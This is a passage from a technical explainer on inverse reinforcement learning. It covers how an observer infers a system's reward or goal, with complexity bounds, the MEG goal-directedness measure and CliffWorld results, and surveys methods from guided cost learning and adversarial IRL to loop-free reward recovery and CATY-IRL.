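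The observer can break the tie by assuming something about how the mouse forms its beliefs. Suppose the mouse starts with no idea whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and then smells it from the left. If smells come from the correct side 80 per cent of the time and the mouse knows this, Bayes' rule gives it a belief of 0.8 that the cheese is on the left. If the mouse then goes left, the observer can conclude that it wants the cheese. But a mouse that dislikes cheese and believes smells usually come from the wrong side would also go left, so the conclusion depends on ruling out that mistake.

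Allowing for mistaken beliefs adds many candidates. If the robot's belief about its own position comes in steps of one tenth, there are about 4 × 10¹³ ways to divide it among 100 cells. A complete POMDP plan has an action for every belief, so the observer can reuse one plan for all of these starting beliefs, and only the scoring takes longer. Incorrect maps require more computation because the observer generally has to plan again for each one. The robot may believe that there is or isn't a wall at each of the 180 boundaries between cells, which makes 2¹⁸⁰ possible maps.

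Compression limits how freely an observer can invoke false beliefs, since the goal-based code should include the bits needed to describe them. Naming one of 4 × 10¹³ beliefs takes 45 bits, more than the entire 38-bit description of the robot in the lit maze. An unusual belief has to predict the robot's moves well enough to save more bits than it adds. In the corridor, though, "wants the cheese, thinks it is on the left" and "avoids the cheese, thinks it is on the right" are about equally long, so an observer can tell from the score that some goal helps to predict the mouse, but not which one.

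### Searching the rewards

The description-length ideal takes the minimum over every reward. If L(r) is the length of the shortest program that computes r, no algorithm can always find it, for the same reason that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Suppose an algorithm could do this for strings. A program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with no program shorter than a million bits. But that program would be only a few thousand bits long, so the string would have a short program, a contradiction.

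An observer can still run all the short programs side by side and keep the shortest one that has produced the right output so far. This gives better and better upper bounds on the length of the shortest program. But the observer never knows when to stop, because a shorter program that is still running may yet produce the same output, and the observer has no general way to tell whether it will finish.

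A fixed code that assigns each reward a definite length avoids this problem, but the number of possible rewards still doubles with each extra bit. Even in the 10 by 10 maze, planning for all rewards of up to 40 bits could take 35 years, and planning for all rewards of up to 60 bits could take 37 million years. A rule of only 30 typed characters, at seven bits each, is 210 bits long.

There is a much quicker way to find rewards that fit. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use a formula that goes back to Ng and Russell's work in 2000. For a finite number of moves, and leaving out the time step, it is

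r(s, a) = V(s) − the average of V(s′) − penalty(s, a)

The observer chooses any value V for each state and any penalty, zero or more, for each action that the system never takes, with no penalty for the actions it does take. These choices determine a reward for which the system's behaviour is optimal, and the observer finds it without planning. The observer can produce every such reward by varying V and the penalties. Zhao and colleagues also show how to estimate this set of rewards from data, with a number of samples and a running time that are polynomial in the size of the MDP. They conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

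This doesn't contradict the 37 million years, because the formula finds rewards that fit the behaviour, while compression requires a short one. If V and all the penalties are 0, the result is the zero reward, which fits every behaviour and so predicts nothing. If V is 0 and every penalty is 1, the reward is −1 for each action that the system avoids. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's construction lowered by 1, and it contains the whole lookup table. For a robot that always takes the shortest route, the set also includes "reach the exit", but most of the other rewards in the set are long lists of unrelated numbers. The formula doesn't help the observer find the shortest one.

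### How much behaviour the observer needs

The number of recorded moves needed can also depend on the size of the environment, though a simple structure might remove this dependence. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, examine linear MDPs, in which d known features describe each state and action. The reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear combinations of these features. Ten features might be enough for a billion states, in which case ten numbers would specify the reward at each time step.

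Lazzati and colleagues proved that, even with this structure, an algorithm must observe a number of expert actions at least proportional to S, the number of states, to learn the whole set of compatible rewards to a given accuracy with high probability. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the observer may ask for its action in any state. Roughly, the expert's action in one state can exclude rewards that its actions in all other states allow, so an observer who hasn't seen that action may have the wrong set.

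The limit disappears if the observer already knows the policy and the states it reaches. The observer then only has to explore the environment, and the number of episodes required is at most about

H⁵ × d × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where H is the number of moves in an episode, ε the accuracy and δ the probability of failure, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. S does not appear. With 25 moves, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 10¹¹ episodes, so a method can be independent of the number of states and still have a very weak guarantee.

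An AI system that the observer can query is closer to this case than an animal or a stranger is. Someone with a copy of a neural network can give it any state as input and read off the probability of each action, without waiting for the state to occur. The observer still has less than the theorem assumes, because they must also find out which states the policy reaches. The bound also counts only episodes, not the computation between them.

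The proportional-to-S result applies to recovering every compatible reward, which a compression test doesn't require. To score "reach the exit" on 50 recorded moves, the observer needs only those moves and a plan. The result still limits what one can conclude from the score. A robot that has visited only the left half of the maze may follow a different rule in the right half, and two rewards that differ only there will have the same corrections. Lazzati and colleagues give up on recovering the whole set and propose CATY-IRL, an algorithm that tests whether a given reward is compatible.

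A short list of features can create the opposite problem. Lazzati and colleagues show that in some linear MDPs the zero reward is the only one that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. This happens when no weighting of the features separates the actions the expert takes from those it avoids. The system may well have a goal that these features cannot express.

### When goal inference is tractable

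In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) treat goal inference as inverse planning. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, yet people often recognise each other's goals within moments. To explain this, the researchers look for restrictions that make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time can grow very fast with some quantity k but only polynomially with everything else. If k is small in everyday situations, inference can be quick even though the general problem is hard.

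Suppose the maze contains k items, and the robot wants to collect some of them in as few moves as possible. To plan for a robot that wants all k, the observer must keep track of which ones it has already picked up, so the number of states is the number of cells times 2ᵏ. Finding the shortest route is a form of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities and is NP-hard. The robot might also want any of 2ᵏ sets of items. Planning for a set of j items requires 2ʲ states per cell, and the total over all the sets is 3ᵏ states per cell.

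In a 100 by 100 maze with five items, the observer can plan for all 32 possible goals using a total of 2.4 million states. With 20 items, planning for every possible goal takes 3.5 × 10¹³ states. Quadrupling the number of cells only quadruples the number of states, while adding four items multiplies it by 81. A large environment with few items can therefore take less computation than a small one with many. As with the balloons, however, the observer's list of items has to include everything the robot wants.

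### What the worst case leaves open

Hardness results of this sort describe how the cost grows on the most difficult inputs, and don't show that any particular environment is difficult. Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the Computational Complexity blog, that good tools now exist for solving or approximating many practical cases of NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem. He adds that a proof of NP-completeness has become a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up. P versus NP was still open in December 2026. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the same blog, that P could differ from NP while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about, or P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

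In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Under the hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on, the time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that the many lower bounds derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true, and that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm only does exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theoretical result therefore makes no practical difference to an observer planning in a maze with doors.

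The agent faces the same computational limits as the observer. If finding the best route takes 15,000 years, the robot isn't following the best route, except by luck or because its particular maze is easy. It must be using a shortcut, and an observer who knew the shortcut could predict the robot's moves with no more computation than the robot uses. Predicting them by exact planning would then be slower and less accurate. But the observer usually doesn't know the shortcut, and has to infer both the shortcut and the reward from the same behaviour.

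## Learning the reward and the planner together

An observer can infer a reward and a shortcut from the same behaviour by training a model of each. A neural network with weights theta represents the reward, and the observer adjusts the weights in small steps so that the reward predicts the behaviour better. A second network, the policy, is a learned planner. It learns to act on the current reward, so the observer doesn't have to compute an exact plan.

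An observer can adopt one of these changes without the other. When MacDermott and colleagues search for an unknown reward, they represent it with a network but keep exact planning.

### Following the gradient

MacDermott and colleagues extend their algorithm for a known reward to find the highest MEG score over all the rewards that one network can represent. They start from random weights. In each round, they plan and adjust beta as before, and also move theta in proportion to the difference between the average gradient of the reward under the real system and its average under the soft-optimal policy.

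The gradient has one number for each weight, which tells the observer how fast the reward of a state rises as that weight increases. To see why the change in theta improves the prediction, write V(s) for the soft maximum of the action values in state s. The definition of the soft-optimal policy then gives

ln π_beta(a) = beta × [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]

Q(s, a) is r(s) plus the average V of the next state. Along a path, the V of each next state cancels on average with the −V of the following move, and the sum over all moves is

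average of Σ ln π_beta(a) = beta × [ average total reward of the system − V(start) ]

For positive beta, V(start) is the most that any policy can earn from the reward plus a bonus of 1/beta for each nat of randomness. The soft-optimal policy already earns this maximum, so a slight change to the policy makes no difference to first order. A small change in theta therefore affects V(start) only through the rewards along the policy's own paths, which gives

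gradient for theta = beta × [ G(system) − G(π_beta) ]

where G is the average, over the paths a policy takes, of the reward gradients summed along the path. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove the case beta = 1. The general case follows because multiplying a reward by a number has the same effect on the soft-optimal policy as multiplying beta by it, which MacDermott and colleagues prove in an appendix.

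The paper's formula for the theta gradient omits the factor of beta. This changes only the step size when beta is positive, but it would move the search in the wrong direction if beta were negative. The pseudocode also has a misprint that sets theta to beta plus the step instead of theta plus the step.

When the reward has one weight per cell, the gradient for a cell is beta times how often the real robot visits it minus how often the predicted robot does, or beta × (real visits − predicted visits). If the real robot reaches the exit on every run and the predicted robot reaches it on one run in fifty, the exit's reward goes up by 0.98 × beta × the step size. The reward goes down in any cell that the predicted robot visits more often than the real robot does.

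Each plan now improves all of the weights at once. In the 10 by 10 maze, 10,000 steps at a millisecond per plan take ten seconds, whereas testing every set of goal cells was infeasible. However, a neural network's score can have many peaks, unlike the score when fitting beta, so the search may stop at a low peak and miss the best reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower bound on MEG. If the observer also estimates the soft values by sampling, the result is only an approximate lower bound.

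The network must not take the robot's actions as input. Otherwise it could represent a reward like Armstrong and Mindermann's, which fits any policy, and every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the reward depend only on chosen variables, such as the state. They mention a penalty for complex rewards as an alternative, but MEG doesn't include one, so it doesn't count the description length of the network's weights.

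### The CliffWorld tests

In CliffWorld, the agent starts in the top left corner of the grid and tries to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. MacDermott and colleagues represented the unknown reward with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 units.

Their first test used ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The scores are in nats:

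| ε | Environment's reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. A flexible network could have found some reward to fit even the most random policies, but the search found almost nothing at ε = 0.7 and above. At ε = 0.1, an observer relying on the higher score would have been wrong about what the policy was built to achieve.

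In the second test, the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four, along the top row and the last column:

| Squares in the goal region | Environment's reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the environment's reward drops because a larger goal region is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best reward stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the network can assign a high reward to those squares alone.

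The layer of 256 units in the first row can represent any reward on 40 cells, including the true one, so the maximum over the class is at least 37.8. The search reached 34.3 on average, with a spread of 2.6 between runs. That is about 3.5 nats (5 bits) short of that bound, even in this tiny environment with exact planning at every step.

MacDermott and colleagues ran these tests on a personal laptop and call them preliminary. Their warning about high-dimensional settings also applies here, because each gradient step requires a new plan, and a single sweep takes five days in the maze with 40 doors.

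One of their theorems can reduce the planning required. If an agent's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent's MEG score for that state, with the best reward, is at least as high as its score for the distant outcome. For example, if a robot's moves on the ground floor affect the rest of its journey only through which staircase it takes, an observer can look for a goal among the staircases and plan for the ground floor alone. The observer can then find evidence that the robot has some goal, but not what it wants upstairs.

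### Replacing the exact plan

Most of the methods that made IRL possible in larger environments date from 2015 to 2024. They usually fix beta at 1 and let the network set the scale of the reward.

Earlier maximum entropy methods wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features that a person had chosen, such as the distance to the nearest wall. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Markus Wulfmeier, Peter Ondruska and Ingmar Posner used a neural network instead. The observer computes the difference between observed and predicted visits, as in the maze, and backpropagation converts it into a change in each weight. On a gridded map, the network can learn its own features with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, so the number of weights in the filters doesn't grow with the map. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated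 Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) applies the idea to boats. One convolutional block extracts features, and another combines them with the vessel's motion to produce a map of rewards. People no longer have to design the features, but the observer still has to plan over the whole grid for each update to predict the visits.

Guided cost learning removes that plan. In a deterministic environment, the maximum entropy model gives each path the probability

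P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths. Soft value iteration calculates Z exactly. In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel estimate it from M sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) × Σ exp(total reward of the path) / q(path)

Here q(path) is the probability that the sampler produces the path. The estimate is right on average for any sampler that can produce every path, but a poor sampler makes it useless in practice. Suppose that a million of the 10¹⁵ paths of 25 moves earn a total reward of 30 and the rest earn 0. Since e³⁰ is about 10¹³, the good paths contribute 10¹⁹ to Z and all the others together only 10¹⁵. A thousand paths drawn uniformly will almost certainly include none of the good ones, so the estimate of Z will be about 10,000 times too small. Each recorded path would then seem to need 13 bits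 fewer than it does. Finn and colleagues therefore train a policy to earn high rewards under the current network, and sample paths from it. They update this policy as the reward changes instead of training a new one from scratch each time.

Adversarial IRL goes a step further and never estimates Z separately. It comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine. A discriminator receives moves from the real system and from the trained policy, and returns the probability that a move came from the real system. It has the form

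D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [ exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a) ]

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

where π(a) is the probability that the trained policy gives to the action in state s. Training alternates between two tasks. The observer adjusts the networks g and h so that D separates the two sources of moves, which is an ordinary classification problem, and then trains the policy with ln D − ln(1 − D) as its reward. This expression equals f − ln π(a), so the policy learns to maximise f while staying as random as it can.

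Suppose the real robot goes left in some cell 90 per cent of the time and f for that move is ln 0.9. If the policy goes left only 30 per cent of the time, D is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, so the discriminator classifies such moves as probably the robot's. Once the policy also goes left 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.5 and the comparison provides no further information.

In f, the network g represents the reward, and h replaces V as the estimate of how promising each state is. For a robot whose goal is the exit, g can be high at the exit and flat elsewhere, while h encodes distances. This separation helps goal attribution by keeping the results of planning out of the reward. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification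 and a Few Regressions* (2025) also lists deterministic transitions as a condition for this.

The justification for the method is disputed. Fu and colleagues derive it from maximum entropy IRL, but *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the policy's training objective doesn't match that of any known adversarial formulation, and proposes a derivation without an adversary. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes that adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that the learned reward matches the true one. It therefore trains the reward partly on true rewards, which aren't available when the goal is unknown.

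### Training in a single loop

The methods so far train the policy in an inner loop and change the reward in an outer loop. If the policy needs 1,000 training steps for each of 1,000 rewards, training takes a million steps. Zeng and colleagues instead alternate between one policy step and one reward step. The policy is then never quite right for the current reward, but it stays close because they let it learn faster than the reward changes. They prove that the number of steps needed to come within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, grows as 1/ε². This point is the global optimum if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but it may be only a local optimum if the reward is a neural network.

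*IQ-Learn* (2021), by Divyansh Garg and colleagues, doesn't train a separate reward at all. It learns a single network for the soft Q-function, from which the policy and the reward both follow by arithmetic:

π(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the average of V(s′)

The first formula is the soft-optimal policy, and the second is soft value iteration rearranged. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so a search over Q-functions can replace a search over rewards. If the four actions in a cell have Q-values of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the robot takes the first with probability 0.71. If that action leads to a cell with V = 2.6 and γ is 0.99, the action's reward is 2 − 0.99 × 2.6 ≈ −0.57.

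This convenience can make the inferred reward less accurate, because Q-values combine what the agent wants with how the environment works, and a small error in them can become a large error in the reward. Zeng and colleagues criticise IQ-Learn because its approximate Q-function doesn't strictly satisfy the equation for soft value iteration, which makes the reward inaccurate and hard to use in a changed environment. This hardly matters for copying behaviour, but deciding whether "reach the exit" explains the behaviour depends on the reward.

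### Starting where the system has been

A learned planner has to discover by trial and error where the rewards are. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a binary tree in which the real system always goes left and ends at the leftmost leaf. During training, the reward network may also put a high value on another leaf. To respond, the policy has to find that leaf among about 10¹⁵ in a tree with 50 levels, and it has to search again whenever the reward moves.

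Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the standard algorithms need a number of interactions proportional to Aᵀ, for A actions and T moves, before their policy earns half as much as the best one.

Their solution is to start the learner in states that the real system, which they call the expert, has visited. One of their algorithms works backwards. It first places the learner in states that the expert reached just before its last move, and learns which final move is best there. Next, it places the learner one move earlier and learns that move, given the choice it has already learned for the last one. It continues back to the start. At every stage the learner chooses one move, so it never has to find a distant reward by luck. Each stage takes a number of interactions of at most about

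ln(number of policies × number of rewards / δ) × T³ × A² / ε²

for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With T = 25, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is 25 million times the logarithm, or 625 million times the logarithm for all 25 stages, against 10¹⁵ for the standard algorithms. With 100 moves, the comparison is between 10¹¹ times the logarithm and 10⁶⁰. The number of rewards matters very little here, since even 2¹⁰⁰ of them add only 69 to the logarithm. But the bound counts interactions with the environment and leaves out the computation needed to choose among the rewards at each stage.

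The guarantee has several conditions:

- The observer must have a simulator that can start from any state. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, which nobody can place in mid-air halfway through.
- The observer must know which states the expert visits at each step.
- The classes of policies and rewards must contain the expert's policy and the true reward, or the bound weakens.
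- The speed-up is exponential only in the hardest environments. Where rewards are easy to find, there is little to gain.

The learner's loss against the expert can also grow with T², compared with T for standard IRL, because one early mistake can lead it into states where it has had no practice. To limit this, Swamy and colleagues mix the two kinds of start in a method called FILTER. In tests on simulated walking robots and two large mazes, with 25 demonstrations each, FILTER learned faster than the standard method in four of the five environments. Starting from the expert's states half the time worked best for walking, while always starting from them worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

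Other researchers get some of the benefit without a resettable simulator. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, add the expert's recorded moves to the policy's training data and use the expert's next actions to estimate values. On four simulated robots, their policies reached 70 per cent of the expert's performance 2.1 to 18 times as fast. Wu and colleagues use pessimism, assigning low values to actions that the data don't contain. In the binary tree, the policy then avoids going right without having to try it.

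These shortcuts are sensible for imitation but riskier for testing a goal, because they bias the planner towards the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Suppose the maze has two exits, the robot always takes the left one, and the candidate reward is 1 for the left exit and 10 for the right. An exact planner would predict that the robot goes right, and the candidate would fail. A learner that starts only on the route to the left exit may never find the other exit. If so, its policy will match the robot's moves, and the candidate will wrongly pass.

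Swamy and colleagues don't need to prevent this, because they only have to match the expert, not find the best policy for each reward. In terms of Alice and Bob, the planner has seen the moves that Bob is supposed to work out. An observer could still use such a planner to find a promising reward, as long as a planner that hasn't seen the recorded moves calculates the final score.

### Wide networks and the global optimum

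The CliffWorld search did not reach a reward that its network could represent. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that gradient search avoids this problem when the networks are wide enough. They represent the reward and the soft Q-function with separate networks, each with one hidden layer. As the layer gets wider, the network behaves more like a weighted sum of fixed random features, and the objective becomes nearly concave in the reward's weights. Any stationary point is then close to a global optimum.

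Their algorithm runs a single loop that updates the Q-function once for each update of the reward. The number of steps it takes to come within ε of the global optimum grows as 1/ε⁸, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes 100 million times as many steps. A second version updates the Q-function more times in each successive round. Its number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, but each round takes longer.

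The theorems also assume that the number of actions is finite, that the distribution of states the agent visits soon depends very little on where it started, and that the hidden layer is very wide. One error term shrinks only with the fourth root of the width, so halving it takes a layer 16 times as wide. Zhang and colleagues name the required width as the main limitation of their work. This requirement also works against compression, because widening the network lengthens the description of the reward.

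In their experiments, the reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the policy trained for ten episodes between updates of the reward. Both choices depart from the conditions of the theorems. With only one recorded path of the expert to learn from, the trained policy earned these total rewards on four simulated robots:

| Robot | Single-loop method | Copying the moves directly | Expert |
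|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,263 | 21 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,075 | −2 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 5,182 | −14 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,920 | 760 | 5,926 |

Direct copying fails because a single path contains too few states, while the single-loop method can also train in the environment. Zhang and colleagues left adversarial IRL out of their results because it performed poorly however they tuned it. These results measure how well the policy performs, which is only indirect evidence about the reward.

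### Removing the loop

The newest methods first learn to predict the system's actions with ordinary supervised learning, then work out a reward for which those actions would be soft-optimal. This avoids training a policy on one reward after another.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* explains why this is possible. One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the probability with which the system takes each action. The soft maximum of these rewards is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is ln 1 = 0 in every state. Every state therefore has the same value, so looking ahead changes nothing, and the soft-optimal policy is exactly the observed one. This reward is a soft version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the policy does, and it also contains the whole policy.

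The observer can get every other reward that fits by choosing any number c(s) for each state and adding c(s) − γ × the average of c(s′) to this one. To single out one reward, the paper fixes the average reward in each state, for example by requiring that doing nothing always earns 0. The observer can then find the reward by solving a linear equation for the value of one fixed policy, which is much easier than planning because there is no best action to search for. This only requires training a classifier for the actions and a regression model for the values. In the experiments, the method stayed accurate as the number of actions grew, including in a test with 20 actions.

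In September 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented a version for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They begin with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in many small steps. It learns in which direction to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. For a soft-optimal expert, that is also the direction in which Q rises fastest, relative to a chosen reference policy. The method uses this fact in three stages:

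1. Train a Q-network to rise in the directions that the diffusion policy gives, and train a value network to match it.
2. Train a network for the part of Q that depends only on the state, which the directions can't reveal, and then fit the values again.
3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q, and train a reward network on the result.

So the method still trains five networks (the diffusion policy, Q, the values, the state-dependent part and the reward), but it never has to train a policy for an intermediate reward. Chen and colleagues compared the training times, in hours, with those of eight other methods:

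| Task | Loop-free | Fastest other method | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 6.88 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 10.88 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.87 | 3.33 | 13.72 |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 8.55 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 1.71 | 3.79 | 14.88 |

The loop-free times include training the diffusion policy. The recovered rewards also correlated more strongly with the true rewards, averaging 0.77 over six tasks, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the method learns Q from examples near the expert's actions.

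These are good results for finding a reward when there is one, as there was in every test. But the construction would also return a reward for a system with no goal, since any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some action-dependent reward. The rules for choosing among the rewards that fit don't favour short descriptions either. Chen and colleagues choose the state-dependent part mainly by keeping the rewards numerically small, and a table of small unrelated numbers can need as long a description as a table of large ones.

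An observer could try to shorten the resulting reward, for instance by keeping only the part that depends on the state. But the shorter reward may imply different behaviour, and the observer has to plan with it to find out. The loop-free methods can therefore find a reward that fits without planning, but an observer who wants a short reward still has to plan.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

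Most of this progress concerns MDPs. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for POMDPs but give algorithms only for MDPs, and the methods of Zeng, Zhang, Chen and their colleagues also assume that the agent sees the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reviews work on partial observation, including IRL methods for POMDPs from 2011 and 2012. It also develops an approach for when the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent's senses are.

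A learned planner could help in the dark maze. A policy network with a memory can learn to act on its past observations without anyone calculating its beliefs. But it learns in the real maze, so it acts as if its beliefs were roughly correct. To model a mouse that thinks smells come from the wrong side, the observer would have to train another policy in a world where they do. Each kind of mistaken belief needs its own trained policy, much as each wrong map needed its own plan.

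The 2025 review also describes inverse rational control, a method for partially observed environments. The observer first learns a map from a continuous range of rewards to the best policy for each, and only then looks for the reward that fits the behaviour.

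## Planning once for many rewards

Because inverse rational control does most of its computation before the search, trying out one more reward takes very little. The total becomes

total cost = cost of preparation + number of candidate rewards × cost of testing one

The preparation is worthwhile if each test then takes much less computation than a new plan. Researchers have prepared different things: a record of how the environment responds to actions, a network that takes the reward as an input, and a classifier trained on the policies of thousands of artificial agents.

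### Exploring without a reward

The observer has had a map of the maze from the start, but in a large environment it may have only a simulator and have to learn what each action does by trying it. Reward-free exploration does this once for all rewards. A learner explores before being told the reward. For any reward, it must then return a policy that earns within ε of the maximum possible, with probability at least 1 − δ.

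Lazzati and colleagues built CATY-IRL on this idea. For each reward that the observer submits, it estimates how far the observed system falls short of the best possible result:

shortfall(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

The shortfall of a reward r is J*(r) − J_E(r), where J*(r) is the highest average total reward that any policy can earn and J_E(r) is what the observed system earns. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup has a shortfall of only 0.01. A reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup has a shortfall of 2. A test that accepts only rewards for which the behaviour is exactly optimal would reject both, although the first is nearly right.

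The method has four steps:

1. Explore the environment and record which state follows each action.
2. Estimate from the recorded behaviour how often the system takes each action in each state. Multiply these frequencies by the rewards and add them up to get J_E(r).
3. Plan for r in the estimated environment to get J*(r).
4. Subtract, and accept r if the shortfall is below a chosen threshold.

The observer explores and counts the frequencies only once. Each new reward needs its own sum and its own plan.

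For an environment stored as a table, the number of episodes of exploration is of order

H³ × S × A × (S + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where H is the number of moves in an episode. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors if the observer may submit any reward. For a single reward known in advance, the S in the brackets disappears. With 100 cells and δ = 0.05, the brackets contain 103 for all rewards and 3 for one, so exploring for every possible reward takes about as many episodes as exploring separately for 34.

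The extra S arises because the observer has to learn more about each action. To plan for one reward, the observer only needs to know the average value of the next state, a single number for each state and action. Another reward gives the states different values, which changes the average. To plan for any reward, the observer must know the probability of every possible next state.

In a linear MDP, that average is always a weighted sum of the d known features of the state and action. The observer needs only d weights per time step to know it in every state, however many states there are. S therefore drops out, and the number of episodes has the same bound as for the earlier observer who already knew the policy. CATY-IRL doesn't need to know it. A number of recorded episodes of order H³ × d × ln(1/δ) / ε² is enough, because judging one reward at a time avoids the lower bound on demonstrations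 for recovering the whole set. With 25 moves, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two bounds on exploration compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Maze | Table of states | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 6 × 10¹⁰ episodes | 10¹¹ episodes |
| 100 by 100 | 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes | 10¹¹ episodes |

These savings reduce exploration, but step 3 still requires planning for each reward. In the small maze, that takes a millisecond per reward, so planning for all 2¹⁰⁰ sets of goal cells is still infeasible. In a linear MDP, the planner doesn't need a table of states, but it has to go through the recorded moves at each time step. With 10¹¹ episodes, that comes to at least 10¹⁴ operations per reward, or more than a day at a billion operations a second. Lazzati and colleagues prove their results without running experiments, so their work doesn't show how much less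 data would be enough in practice.

Zhao and colleagues also use reward-free exploration in a version of their method where the observer can explore the environment and ask what the system would do in any state. The same exploration therefore works both for recovering the whole set of rewards that fit and for checking them one by one.

### From shortfall to description length

A small shortfall doesn't show that a system has a goal, because the zero reward has a shortfall of 0 for every system. Doubling every reward also doubles the shortfall, so Lazzati and colleagues compare only rewards on the same scale. They considered the ratio J_E / J* instead, which is unaffected by doubling but changes when a constant is added to every reward. They show that a measure unaffected by either change could show only which of two totals is higher, not by how much.

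The description length avoids both problems, since the zero reward saves no bits and fitting beta cancels the units. It is also closely related to the shortfall. The earlier formula for the average log-probability of a soft-optimal policy can be rearranged to give

corrections per episode, in nats = beta × [V(start) − J_E(r)]

V(start) approaches J*(r) as beta grows, so the expression in brackets is a soft version of the shortfall.

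Lazzati and colleagues don't calculate this score, but it could be calculated from their exploration, which lets the observer estimate the total reward of every policy under every reward function. The estimates would need to be more accurate, though, because at beta = 20 an error of 0.1 in the brackets changes the description length by 2 nats per episode.

### Separating the policy from the reward

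To avoid planning again for each reward, the observer needs to store the results of planning in a form that works for any reward. This is easy for a fixed policy. Suppose a robot is three moves from the exit, walks straight there and stays. With γ = 0.9, a visit now counts as 1, a visit one move later as 0.9, and so on. The discounted visits are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the three cells on the way and 7.29 for the exit. If the exit gives a reward of 1 per visit, the policy's value is 7.29. If the second cell also gives a reward of −1, the value is 7.29 − 0.9 = 6.39. These discounted visits are called the successor measure, and the policy's value for any reward is their sum, weighted by the reward in each cell.

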